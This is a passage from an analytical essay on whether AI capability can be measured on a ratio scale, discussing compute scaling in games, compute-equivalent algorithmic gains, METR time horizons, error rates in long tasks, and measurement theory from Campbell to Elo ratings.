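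strength ∝ C^α,

where the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. They estimate α at about 1.3 for Hex, whereas the model of random draws requires exactly 1. With an exponent of 1.3, doubling the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Pooled budgets then buy more strength than the sum of what they would buy separately.

The pattern also holds only in the middle of the compute range. On each board, players needed a minimum amount of compute to do better than random play, and this minimum rose fourfold with each step up in board size. Extra compute stops helping once a player plays perfectly, and the compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold per step. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that between these two limits, the gain in Elo per tenfold increase in compute was the same on every board size.

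Jones varied the training budget, so even a perfect match would not show how to join finished players. Two copies of one trained player presumably have the same pool of strategies, so combining them would add no new draws. Players from separate training runs might have different strategies, but something would have to judge which of their suggested moves was better.

Operations also differ in how useful they are. Jones varied how much compute a player used to search for moves during a game, and found that ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the compute used in play. Players with the same total compute can therefore differ in strength, depending on how it is divided between training and play.

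### Other games

In the model of random draws, doubling the compute adds 120 Elo points and increasing it tenfold adds 400. The gains in other games are much smaller. In the table, a tied game counts as half a win.

| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Exponent α | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 400 | 1 | 67% |
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
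| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Go programs | 246 | 0.62 | 61% |

The exponent for Connect Four and Pentago comes from Neumann and Gros. They do not know why it is so much lower than in Hex, but suggest the games or the network designs may be responsible. The chess and Go figures come from Thompson and colleagues, who compared historical programs. The newer programs generally had better algorithms as well as more compute, so some of the gain may not be due to compute. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had estimated a similar 200 points for chess.

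Thompson and colleagues count chess among their examples of linear improvement from exponential growth in compute. But an Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of playing strength. The same chess programs' odds of winning grew in proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.6.

Matches between copies of the same chess engine remove the differences between programs, but the gain from doubling compute still isn't constant. In a computer-chess forum post, *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, Blass cites matches between copies of the engine Stockfish. A copy that could examine 200 positions had an advantage of 40 Elo points over one that could examine 100. At 6,250 positions against 3,125, the advantage was 286 points, and another doubling also gave 286.

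The gain shrinks at higher levels. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos derived a rule of thumb from results for another engine, Houdini 3. If the engine examines N positions per move, doubling N adds about 18,100/(log N)² points. With natural logarithms, this is 95 points at a million positions and 53 at a hundred million. It equals the random-draw model's 120 points only at around 215,000 positions. These are hobbyists' tests of particular engines, but they show that one doubling can add several times as many points as another.

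A test on the same forum, titled *Stockfish 8*, comes closer to physically joining two resources. One copy of the engine ran on a single processor thread, and the other ran on two threads with half as much time on the clock. Over 3,000 games, the copy with two threads scored 49.0%, so the compute of the two threads added up almost completely. Doubling the time at this level added about 90 points, which still falls short of the model.

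### Rating improvements by the compute they save

Researchers also compare training recipes without using any scale of capability, by measuring how much compute an improvement saves. If the old recipe needs C operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C′, the *compute-equivalent gain* is C/C′. Multiplying the compute of a training run by this gain gives its *effective compute*. A run of 10²² operations with a tenfold gain has 10²³ operations of effective compute, because the old recipe would have needed that many to match it.

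*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the 2012 method needed 44 times as many operations as the 2019 method to classify images equally well. This is a true ratio, and anyone with enough computers could check it. But it compares two amounts of compute at one level of performance, and the ratio may be different at another level.

Suppose the old recipe follows L = A · C^(−α) and the new one follows L = B · C′^(−β). Setting the losses equal and solving for C′ gives a gain of

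C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new recipe has the steeper curve, the gain grows with C. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, for example, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a hundredfold increase in compute makes the gain 2.5 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues found such a difference between two designs for language models, the older LSTM and the Transformer, on which most current language models rely. Their networks all had fewer than 30 million weights. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower, better level. They extrapolated a gain of about 77 at the training budgets of 2017. Most of the smaller improvements they tested together, such as newer activation functions, seemed to give about the same gain at every scale.

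An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), treated changes in the exponents as negligible because they added little to curves fitted to data on historical models. It estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. The table compares this figure with Gundlach and colleagues' estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Changes tested on small models | 7.9 |
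| The same, with published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, data and tokenizers | 76 |
| Extrapolation to the training budgets of 2023 | 3,360 |
| Curves fitted to historical models | 22,000 |

None of these is the single efficiency gain for the period. Gundlach and colleagues get their largest figure by extrapolating from about 10¹⁶ operations to 1.3 × 10²², so a small error in the exponents would change it a lot. The figure of 22,000 is uncertain because compute budgets grew as recipes improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. According to one critique that Gundlach and colleagues cite, correcting for this could reduce the figure about tenfold. Even with perfect data, the first rows would differ from the third, because a gain that depends on scale has no single value.

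The efficiency gain also depends on which older recipe is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The gain from these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays twofold relative to ordinary Transformers.

The improvements themselves can be added if they save compute independently, because their gains then multiply and the logarithms of the gains add. But the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested partly overlapped, as do the sets of tasks that different models solve. The joint gain was 7.9, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7. Making the same change twice adds nothing, because the recipe already includes the better design after the first change.

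Economists often write capability as A · T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that this formula starts from an index of capability defined to be proportional to compute when algorithms don't change. Doubling compute doubles capability only because the index is defined that way. The paper rejects the formula because of results by Gundlach and colleagues, and offers an extreme alternative in which capability is min(A, T) · T. With A = 8 and T = 2, capability is 4. Doubling A leaves it at 4, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms, while doubling T raises it to 16. In the usual formula, either change would double capability from 16 to 32.

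Sometimes the older recipe can't reach the new level of performance with any realistic amount of compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* warns that such comparisons can yield an astronomical number with little meaning. If the older recipe stops improving before it reaches that level, no amount of compute will get it there, and the compute-equivalent gain does not exist.

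## Chaining subtasks into longer tasks

Tasks can also be joined, by having a system complete one and then another. Human working time adds up along such a chain, so an hour's work followed by two hours' work takes three hours. METR, a research non-profit, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. If long tasks are chains of short ones, one might call a system that can complete two-hour tasks twice as capable as one that can complete only one-hour tasks.

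### How difficulty adds along a chain

Suppose a system has to complete both task a and task b, and success at one does not affect success at the other. Its chance of completing the pair is

p(a ∘ b) = p(a) · p(b),

so if d(a) = −ln p(a), then

d(a ∘ b) = d(a) + d(b).

This mirrors the negative log failure rate for repeated attempts, with success and failure exchanged.

The quantity d measures how difficult a task is for one system, and it behaves like length. The order and grouping of the tasks in a chain don't affect the chain's difficulty, and adding any task that the system sometimes fails makes the chain harder. A long enough chain of easy tasks is harder than any single task that the system sometimes completes. For example, a chain of 69 tasks, each with a 99% chance of success, is slightly harder than one task with a 50% chance.

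But d measures the difficulty of tasks, and the ratio between two tasks' difficulties depends on which system attempts them. If one system completes task a 90% of the time and task b 81% of the time, b is twice as difficult as a, because 0.81 is 0.9 squared. For a system that completes a 50% of the time and b 40% of the time, b is only about 1.3 times as difficult.

### A constant rate of failure

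Human time and difficulty both add along a chain, so the simplest hypothesis is that they are proportional. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed this for AI agents. Let S(t) be a system's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. If a task of t + u minutes is no more than a task of t minutes followed by one of u minutes, then

S(t + u) = S(t) · S(u).

The only steadily decreasing functions that satisfy this equation have the form

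S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h),

where λ is a constant failure rate per minute of human time and h = ln 2/λ. At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the system's half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. A system with a half-life of 60 minutes succeeds on 25% of 120-minute tasks and 12.5% of 180-minute tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord uses the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

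In this model, the task length for any other success rate p is h · ln p/ln 0.5. That is 0.322 of the half-life for 80%, about a seventh for 90%, and about a seventieth for 99%.

If the model held for every system and every task, it would give stable ratios between systems. A system with a half-life of 120 minutes would do as well on any task as a system with a half-life of 60 minutes does on a task half as long. But this factor of two would come from joining tasks rather than systems. Joining two systems along a chain means something like a relay, in which each does half the work. Their failure rates then average, as temperatures do when equal volumes of water mix. Two systems with half-lives of 60 minutes form a team with a half-life of 60 minutes, and systems with half-lives of 60 and 180 minutes form a team with a half-life of 90 minutes. The operation is idempotent, so a relay of equal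 systems has the same half-life as its members.

### How METR measures time horizons

Ord's data came from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast, takes eight hours. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks it relied on researchers' estimates. Each AI agent made about eight attempts at every task.

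METR fits a curve to each agent's results, in which the chance of success depends on the logarithm of task length. In terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the curve is

odds of success = (h/t)^β,

where h is the agent's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which its odds are even, and β says how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h · 4^(−1/β).

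This curve has two adjustable numbers, whereas the constant-rate model has only the half-life, so the model can be tested by using the 50% horizon to predict the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR found horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across AI models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the constant-rate model predicts about three times.

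The constant-rate model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On the original suite, METR estimated Claude's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, but the constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The table compares the constant-rate model with the METR-type curve that passes through both estimates (β of about 0.58).

| Task length | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on a curve of METR's type |
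|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

Opus 4.5 fails more short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and by this curve it should complete more long ones.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a February 2026 post, Ord gave up his hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a curve on which −ln S(t) is proportional to t^κ. A κ of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a κ below 1 gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. Every model had a κ below 1, mostly near 0.6, and people had one of about 0.37. With a κ of 0.6, a task twice as long is only about 1.5 times as difficult, so difficulty no longer adds up in proportion to human time. Even this curve predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. Ord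 had expected a lower κ for that model, which would have explained the gap between its horizons, but the estimate was much like the others, and he suspects noise.

### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

The gap could also arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, even if the failure rate on each kind of task is constant. Suppose a system has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks at every length, and 20 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 80% on tasks of 41 minutes and 50% on tasks of 194 minutes. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 194 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 62 minutes. The average falls quickly at first because the system soon fails at the hard tasks, and then slowly because most of its remaining successes are on the easy ones. The same effect makes coverage grow slowly when a model makes repeated attempts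 at problems of unequal difficulty.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of constant failure rates can reproduce METR's curve exactly if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Under the same condition, a suitable mixture of rising failure rates can also reproduce it. Opus 4.5 meets the condition, with a ratio of less than a tenth. METR's curve for such a model therefore can't show whether the model gets more or less likely to fail as it works through a task.

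One way to find out is to compare how often two runs of the same task both succeed with how often a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of completing a task of length t twice is (e^(−λt))², or e^(−λ · 2t), which is also the chance of completing a task of the same kind that is twice as long. This holds for every kind of task, so it also holds for the average over a mixture of kinds, if the mixture is the same at every length.

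A model's repeated runs at the same task agree more often than a constant failure rate would predict. For the leading models in METR's original data, Zhao's median estimate implies that succeeding twice at a task is about as hard as succeeding once at a task 1.3 times as long. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord inferred. But in METR's newer data, the result disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing. Runs may also agree for other reasons, such as a shared fault in the equipment.

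Even a firm result would have two possible explanations. The failure rate might rise as the agent works, or longer tasks might be harder per minute from the start. Zhao points out that METR's data cannot distinguish between these because they never include the same task at two lengths. The constant-rate model assumes that a 60-minute task can be treated as the first 60 minutes of a two-hour task.

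### Whether METR's long tasks are chains

One of METR's one-minute tasks is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. Sixty such lookups would take a person about an hour, and a system that gets each right 99% of the time would get all sixty right 55% of the time. Another METR task, which takes people 56 minutes, is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, then write a program that does the conversion. Joining sixty lookups could not produce this task, because the rules have to fit all the examples together, while each looked-up fact can be forgotten once it is written down. Skill at one of these jobs is therefore little evidence of skill at the other, although both take about an hour.

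If METR's tasks were chains of similar steps, a 30-minute task would be 15 times as difficult as a 2-minute task, with difficulty measured as −ln p. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated difficulty from the results of 26 AI models on METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks. They let difficulty vary freely with human time instead of assuming a straight line, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for an AI system to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

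The times people take on separate tasks don't always add. When METR gave its contractors problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Adding simple comments to ten files took the maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. Much of a newcomer's time goes into learning how the software works, and someone who has fixed one bug can use some of that knowledge on the next. Two jobs that would each take a newcomer an hour alone may therefore take less than two hours when done one after the other.

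The contractors' figures also show that changing the people who set the times can change the ratios between those times, unlike changing inches to centimetres. Two of the problems took maintainers about five minutes each, but contractors took 69 minutes on one and 93 minutes, about a third longer, on the other.

### Errors in long tasks

Some experiments use tasks that are chains. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested language models on artificial tasks of varying length, in 10,664 runs. Of three simple curves, the one with a constant chance of failure per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. So Ord's first model may describe chains well, even if METR's tasks are not chains. But the kind of task affected how fast success fell almost as much as the choice of model did, so one half-life per model would not be enough.

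In the remaining combinations, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then failed. The product rule gives the wrong answer in these cases. Two chains just below the critical length are each almost certain to succeed, so multiplying their success probabilities gives a high probability for the joined chain, but the joined chain exceeds the critical length and fails.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) reports that a model is more likely to make a mistake when the text it is working from contains its own earlier mistakes. This would not change the success rate in a strict chain, where the first mistake has already failed the task, but it matters in work where an agent can make a mistake, notice it and carry on.

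Most real work is like that, and models have become better at it. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs by two OpenAI models and found that repeating an action that didn't work caused 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, but only 2 of 32 for the later model o1. An agent that recovers from a mistake doesn't need every step to succeed, so its chance of completing the task is no longer simply the product of its chances on the separate steps.

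Engineers can also add error correction from outside the model. In 2025, researchers had a system complete a million-step task by splitting it into very small steps and having models vote on each. A model that errs on 1% of steps would make about 10,000 errors in a million steps. If eleven votes decide each step and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in two billion steps, and the whole chain succeeds 99.96% of the time. Shared errors would make the voting less reliable. The method also needs a task that someone can divide into steps with clear answers, and in many projects that division is the hard part.

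Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the idea of a constant error rate altogether. Their target is an argument about the tokens in a model's output. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is entirely right only 37% of the time, and long texts are almost certain to fail. They reply that only about 5–10% of tokens are key decisions, and that errors on the rest become rare as the text goes on. In their model,

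P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where n is the number of tokens, k the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non the two error rates. If k grows more slowly than n, success falls more slowly than the simple argument predicts. If k stops growing, success eventually stops falling.

This plausibly explains why models can write long coherent texts, but it is weak evidence about long tasks. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled it from other people's results and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their model still multiplies chances, but it counts fewer decisions in a text of a given length. Suppose k is the square root of n. One long text is then easier than a chain of short ones with the same total length, because its parts share decisions. A text of 1,600 tokens has 40 key tokens, while four separate texts of 400 tokens have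 20 each, or 80 in all. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the others, the single text is right 67% of the time and the four texts are all right 45% of the time.

### From task lengths to systems

METR later estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes, a ratio of about 2.45 to 1. The ratio of their 80% horizons is only about 1.4 to 1. Both are true ratios of task lengths, and they stay the same in minutes or hours. But they compare the models at different success rates, and there is no better reason to use one rate than the other to define how many times as capable Opus 4.6 is.

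The two ratios differ because the two models' success rates fall at different speeds as tasks get longer. If β were the same for both, the ratio of their horizons would be the same at every success rate. If that shared β were 0.6 and the horizon ratio were 2.45, the newer model's odds of success would be 1.7 times the older model's on every task. One could then call the newer model either 2.45 times or 1.7 times as capable, and no joining of systems would determine which figure to use.

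Nguyen and Fithian found another reason not to take the minutes literally. They gave each AI model an ability score, based on its odds of success across all the tasks, then stretched and shifted the scores to fit METR's chart. The rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's estimates, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore show ability on an interval scale, even though its axis is labeled in minutes.

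Treating the minutes as amounts of capability also implies strangely large jumps between models. If capability is proportional to the 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 has 293 units and Opus 4.6 has 426 more. The step between these two successive versions would then exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the step would be about 40% as large as all the progress before it. The problem isn't limited to these two models, because each time a quantity doubles, it grows by as much as its whole previous total. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so by this measure every seven months would bring as much progress as the entire history of AI until then.

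One explanation is that the time a person needs rises exponentially with difficulty. An adult who knows the multiplication tables can answer from them at once, while a child still learning them has to work the answer out, and an advanced problem may take the same adult weeks of study. If so, steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in horizons, and the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of ability. On that measure, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is a little over one doubling, about the same as going from a one-hour horizon to two and a half hours.

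A defender of the linear reading can reply that employers buy work by the hour. If people pay twice as much for a two-day job as for a one-day job, a system that can do the two-day job is worth more on a scale where ratios are meaningful. The strange consequence would then be true, and our feeling that progress has been steadier may be as poor a guide as our ears are to the intensity of a sound.

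The reply is right that working hours add, but they measure the amount of work, as throughput does. Ten copies of a system with a one-hour horizon can deliver ten hours of work even though none of them can do a ten-hour job. A longer horizon makes new jobs possible, and their value depends on the jobs, so the hourly price of labour doesn't determine how much more capable the system with the longer horizon is.

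According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR put that model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to time and difficult to score automatically. The existing tasks also leave out much of ordinary work, since none requires an agent to cooperate or compete with anyone else.

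Even with a better set of tasks, the 50% horizon could be the same for systems with different failure rates. Kwa and colleagues note that a system would have an infinite 50% horizon if it could complete at least half of the tasks that experts can do, however long they take. That system might fail at half of the tasks it tried, yet have the same horizon as one that failed at only a tenth.

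## Whether a ratio scale needs a joining operation

Voting, repeated attempts, parallel copies, added compute and chained tasks have all failed to add capability the way joining rods adds length. This does not necessarily rule out measuring capability on a ratio scale. When physicists in the 1930s raised a similar objection to measuring sensations such as loudness, other researchers responded by working out several ways to get a scale without adding anything.

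### The committee on sensory measurement

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee of physicists and psychologists, including Campbell, to consider whether anyone could measure sensations. According to *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986), a majority declared in the final report of 1940 that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible, because nobody could find a suitable way of joining sensations. Part of the dispute concerned a loudness scale that the American psychologist S. S. Stevens had published with a colleague in 1938.

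Reese (1943), in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, sets out the physicists' reasoning that numbers given to objects can express only what experiment has shown about them. If one tone is louder than another, the labels 4 and 2 record their order, but 9 and 2 would record it equally well, so the labels don't show that the first tone is twice as loud. To show that, someone would have to join the quieter tone to another of the same loudness and find that the pair matches the louder one. Psychologists had no way of joining loudnesses that passed the tests for addition, so the physicists concluded that the psychologists' scales were not measurements. Guild, one of the physicists, complained that calling such scales measurements "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse".

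Guild also held that temperature is not measurable "in the true sense of the term", because no operation adds temperatures. He accepted, though, that scientists could use thermometer readings to discover laws. If capability is unmeasurable because it has no joining operation, then so is temperature, and few people would accept that.

Luce and Suppes agree with the critics that the classical model of measurement was mostly unsuited to psychology, but reject their conclusion that no scientifically sound measurement was possible there. Stevens replied to the critics that what matters is which changes to the numbers leave their content intact, and he introduced the terms "ratio scale" and "interval scale" to classify scales by the changes they allow. He asked listeners to give tones numbers in proportion to their loudness. The results were fairly systematic, but Narens and Luce object that intuition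 is not enough to establish that such numbers form a ratio scale.

Michell (2004) argues in *History and Philosophy of Measurement* that joining is one kind of evidence that an attribute is a quantity, but does not make it one. Putting two weights in the same pan of a balance gives direct evidence about weight, and a law or a pattern of trade-offs can give indirect evidence about other attributes. He credits the medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus with seeing that a quality such as heat can increase without gaining a new part, as when a liquid warms up. But he insists that we can't assume an attribute is a quantity just because it comes in greater and lesser degrees. Anyone who proposes an indirect test has to show that it can distinguish a quantity from a mere ranking.

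### Ratios obtained through a law

Density has ratios because weight is proportional to volume for any one substance. A litre of mercury weighs as much as 13½ litres of water, which anyone can check with a balance.

That is a ratio of weights, however, and turning it into a ratio of densities involves a choice. If we squared all densities, mercury would be about 182 times as dense as water, and the new numbers would still rank samples correctly by weight if we squared the volumes too. Narens and Luce conclude that the ranking supports only a *log-interval scale*, on which the unit and exponent are arbitrary (the permitted change is x → s·x^r, with s and r positive). Physicists turn it into a ratio scale by setting the exponent to 1, which keeps volume in ordinary litres.

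A law of this kind for capability would need a quotient that stays the same for each model across tasks. Negative log failure rates do not provide one. The ratio between two models' values can be 2 on one task and 69 on a harder one, whereas the ratio of mercury's density to water's is the same whatever volumes are measured.

A mercury thermometer relies on a weaker kind of law. Its makers postulate that equal increases in the volume of mercury correspond to equal increases in temperature. Guild pointed out that this postulate needs no confirmation, because it defines what equal increases in temperature are. The result is an interval scale, whose zero can be set at any temperature.

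Absolute temperature has ratios because of a law about heat engines. An engine takes heat Q₁ from a hot body, passes heat Q₂ to a colder one and turns the difference into work. For an ideal engine, one that could run backwards without loss, the ratio Q₁/Q₂ depends only on the two temperatures, whatever the engine is made of. If a second ideal engine takes in Q₂ and passes Q₃ to a still colder body, then

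(Q₁/Q₂) · (Q₂/Q₃) = Q₁/Q₃.

Because the ratios multiply in this way, one can give every temperature a number T such that Q₁/Q₂ = T₁/T₂. A body at 600 kelvins (327 °C) is twice as hot as one at 300 kelvins (27 °C) in the sense that an ideal engine running between them takes in heat from the hotter body and passes half of it to the colder one. Establishing this ratio doesn't require joining two temperatures. When water is mixed, the heat adds but the temperatures average, in kelvins just as in Celsius.

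In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a temperature scale that was in effect the logarithm of the thermodynamic scale he defined in the 1850s. Ratios on the later scale correspond to differences on the earlier one, where absolute zero would lie infinitely far down. The behaviour of heat engines is compatible with both scales, so Thomson had a choice between them.

### Trade-offs, and joining that does not add

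In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a method, *conjoint measurement*, that needs only an attribute that depends on two factors and a ranking of their combinations. Nothing has to be measured beforehand. For AI, the factors could be models and tasks, with each model–task pair ranked by the chance of success. A model that is ahead of another on one task must be ahead on every task, and a task that is harder for one model must be harder for all. Another condition, double cancellation, requires that if model B does no better on task x than A does on y, and C does no better on y than B does on z, then C does no better on x than A does on z. (This follows if each result is the sum of a number for the model and a number for the task, because adding b + x ≤ a + y to c + y ≤ b + z gives c + x ≤ a + z.) If these conditions hold, along with versions of the Archimedean condition and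 solvability, every model and every task can be given a number so that the sums reproduce the ranking. The usual result is an interval scale, so the gaps between models can be compared but "twice as capable" still has no meaning. In the 1970s researchers used this method to construct standard sequences for loudness, the attribute that the committee had argued about. With AI, the first condition fails whenever two models change places between tasks, so the method would need a narrow set of tasks.

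A joining operation can also produce a ratio scale without being additive. One example is the rule that two observers with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ have a joint sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂)/√2. This operation cannot be additive because the result depends on how the observers are grouped. The formula remains true if we multiply every sensitivity by the same positive number, but fails if we add the same nonzero constant to each. "Twice as sensitive" therefore has a meaning that people could check. Two equal observers together are √2 times as sensitive as one of them, and joining two such pairs gives √2 × √2 = 2 times the sensitivity of one observer. Joining the same four people one at a time gives only about 1.91 times.

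Narens and Luce ask which scales such operations can produce when no object is special, meaning that anything one can say about an object using only comparison and joining is equally true of every other. Rods meet this condition. If fixing a finite number of values also fixes the whole scale, only three types are possible: a ratio scale, an interval scale, and a type in between, on which the zero is free but units can differ only by powers of some fixed factor. Luce and Narens (1983) prove in *Symmetry, Scale Types, and Generalizations of Classical Physical Measurement* that, under these conditions, any operation that is not idempotent produces a ratio scale, whether or not it is additive.

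This widens the search for a way of joining AI systems, but the operations examined so far still don't work. Averaging is idempotent, meaning that the average of two equal values is that same value. When systems vote or pool their solved tasks, the result depends on which questions each one gets right, so it is not a function of how capable the two systems are. Accuracy raises a further problem because it has a maximum, and no system can score higher than one that answers everything correctly. Probability also has a maximum, since no event can be more probable than a certain one, and Narens and Luce describe the classification of such cases as wide open.

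Physicists do not always use a joining operation to define ratios, even when they have one. Suppose a spaceship passes the Earth at half the speed of light and fires a probe forwards at half the speed of light relative to the ship. Measured from the Earth, the probe moves at 0.8 times the speed of light. Narens and Luce explain that this way of joining speeds meets the conditions for addition, so there is a scale on which the probe is twice as fast as the ship. On the ordinary scale, it is 1.6 times as fast. Physicists keep the ordinary scale because they want speed to equal distance divided by time.

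### Strength measured by winning odds

Games provide a ratio scale that requires no joining of players. In a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each player has a positive strength s, and player a beats player b with probability

s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)).

The odds that a wins are therefore s(a)/s(b). A player with twice the opponent's strength has odds of 2 to 1 and wins two games in three. Multiplying every strength by the same number changes none of the predictions, so only the unit is arbitrary. Some public leaderboards use models of this kind to rank chatbots based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

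Elo ratings are logarithms of these strengths:

R = 400 · log₁₀ s + constant.

Doubling the strength adds 400 · log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, to the Elo rating. Because the constant is arbitrary, Elo ratings form an interval scale, and the ratio of two ratings has no useful meaning. For example, ratings of 2,000 and 1,000 correspond to strengths that differ by a factor of 316.

For the strengths to exist, the odds have to multiply, like the heat ratios of ideal engines:

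odds(a, c) = odds(a, b) · odds(b, c).

If A's odds against B are 2 to 1, and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, then A's odds against C must be 6 to 1, so A wins about 86% of their games. If odds multiply like this for all players, we can choose any player r, give r a strength of 1, and give everyone else a strength equal to their odds against r. The ratio of player a's strength to player b's is then odds(a, r)/odds(b, r), which equals odds(a, b) because odds multiply.

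Results can easily break the rule. If A beats B two games in three, B beats C two games in three, and C beats A two games in three, no set of strengths fits. Ten players form 45 pairs, but the model has only nine adjustable ratios of strength, so many of its predictions could turn out wrong. When the results fit the model, "twice as strong" is a claim about the players that holds against every opponent. For the programs that played Hex, strength in this sense was fairly close to proportional to training compute.

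However, the ratio depends on the format of the contest. If two players switch from single games to best-of-three matches, a player who wins each game with probability p wins the match with probability p²(3 − 2p). For p = 2/3 this is 20/27, so the odds are 20 to 7, or about 2.86 to 1. The ratio of the players' strengths has risen from 2 to 2.86, although neither player has changed.

The product rule might show which format is right. The table covers the case where the rule holds for single games and the odds are 2 to 1 both between A and B and between B and C.

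| Format | A against B, and B against C | Product of the two | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Best of three | 2.86 | 8.16 | 8.62 |
| Play until someone leads by two games | 4 | 16 | 16 |

Best-of-three matches break the rule slightly, which is a reason not to base the scale on them. But matches that continue until someone leads by two games follow it exactly. In that format, a player who wins the first two games wins the match, and if each player wins one, they are back where they started. If a player wins a single game with probability p, the odds of winning the match are therefore p²/(1 − p)², the square of the odds in a single game. Single games and these matches both pass the test, but if A is twice as strong as B when measured by single games, A is four times as strong when measured by matches. Choosing between the two formats is like choosing the exponent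 for density, and until someone makes that choice, the results support only a log-interval scale.

AI evaluators face the same choice. If one judge prefers a chatbot's answers by odds of 2 to 1, a majority of three independent judges with the same preferences would favour the chatbot by 2.86 to 1.

### Demand scales designed to have ratios

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues set out to build ratio scales for AI in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; a later version appeared in *Nature* in 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, at levels from 0 to 5 or more. OpenAI's model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people. The researchers then fitted a curve of success against demand for each of 15 language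 models. They treat a model's ability as roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. Testing more models does not change this figure, which is an advantage over methods that estimate ability from the results of a whole group.

Zhou and colleagues say they designed the demand scales as ratio scales, with zero meaning no demand. They want a question at level 6 to demand twice as much as one at level 3. They explain this doubling through the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which is supposed to halve when demand doubles.

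Their own curve does not have this property. It is a logistic curve, on which the log odds are

k(θ − x),

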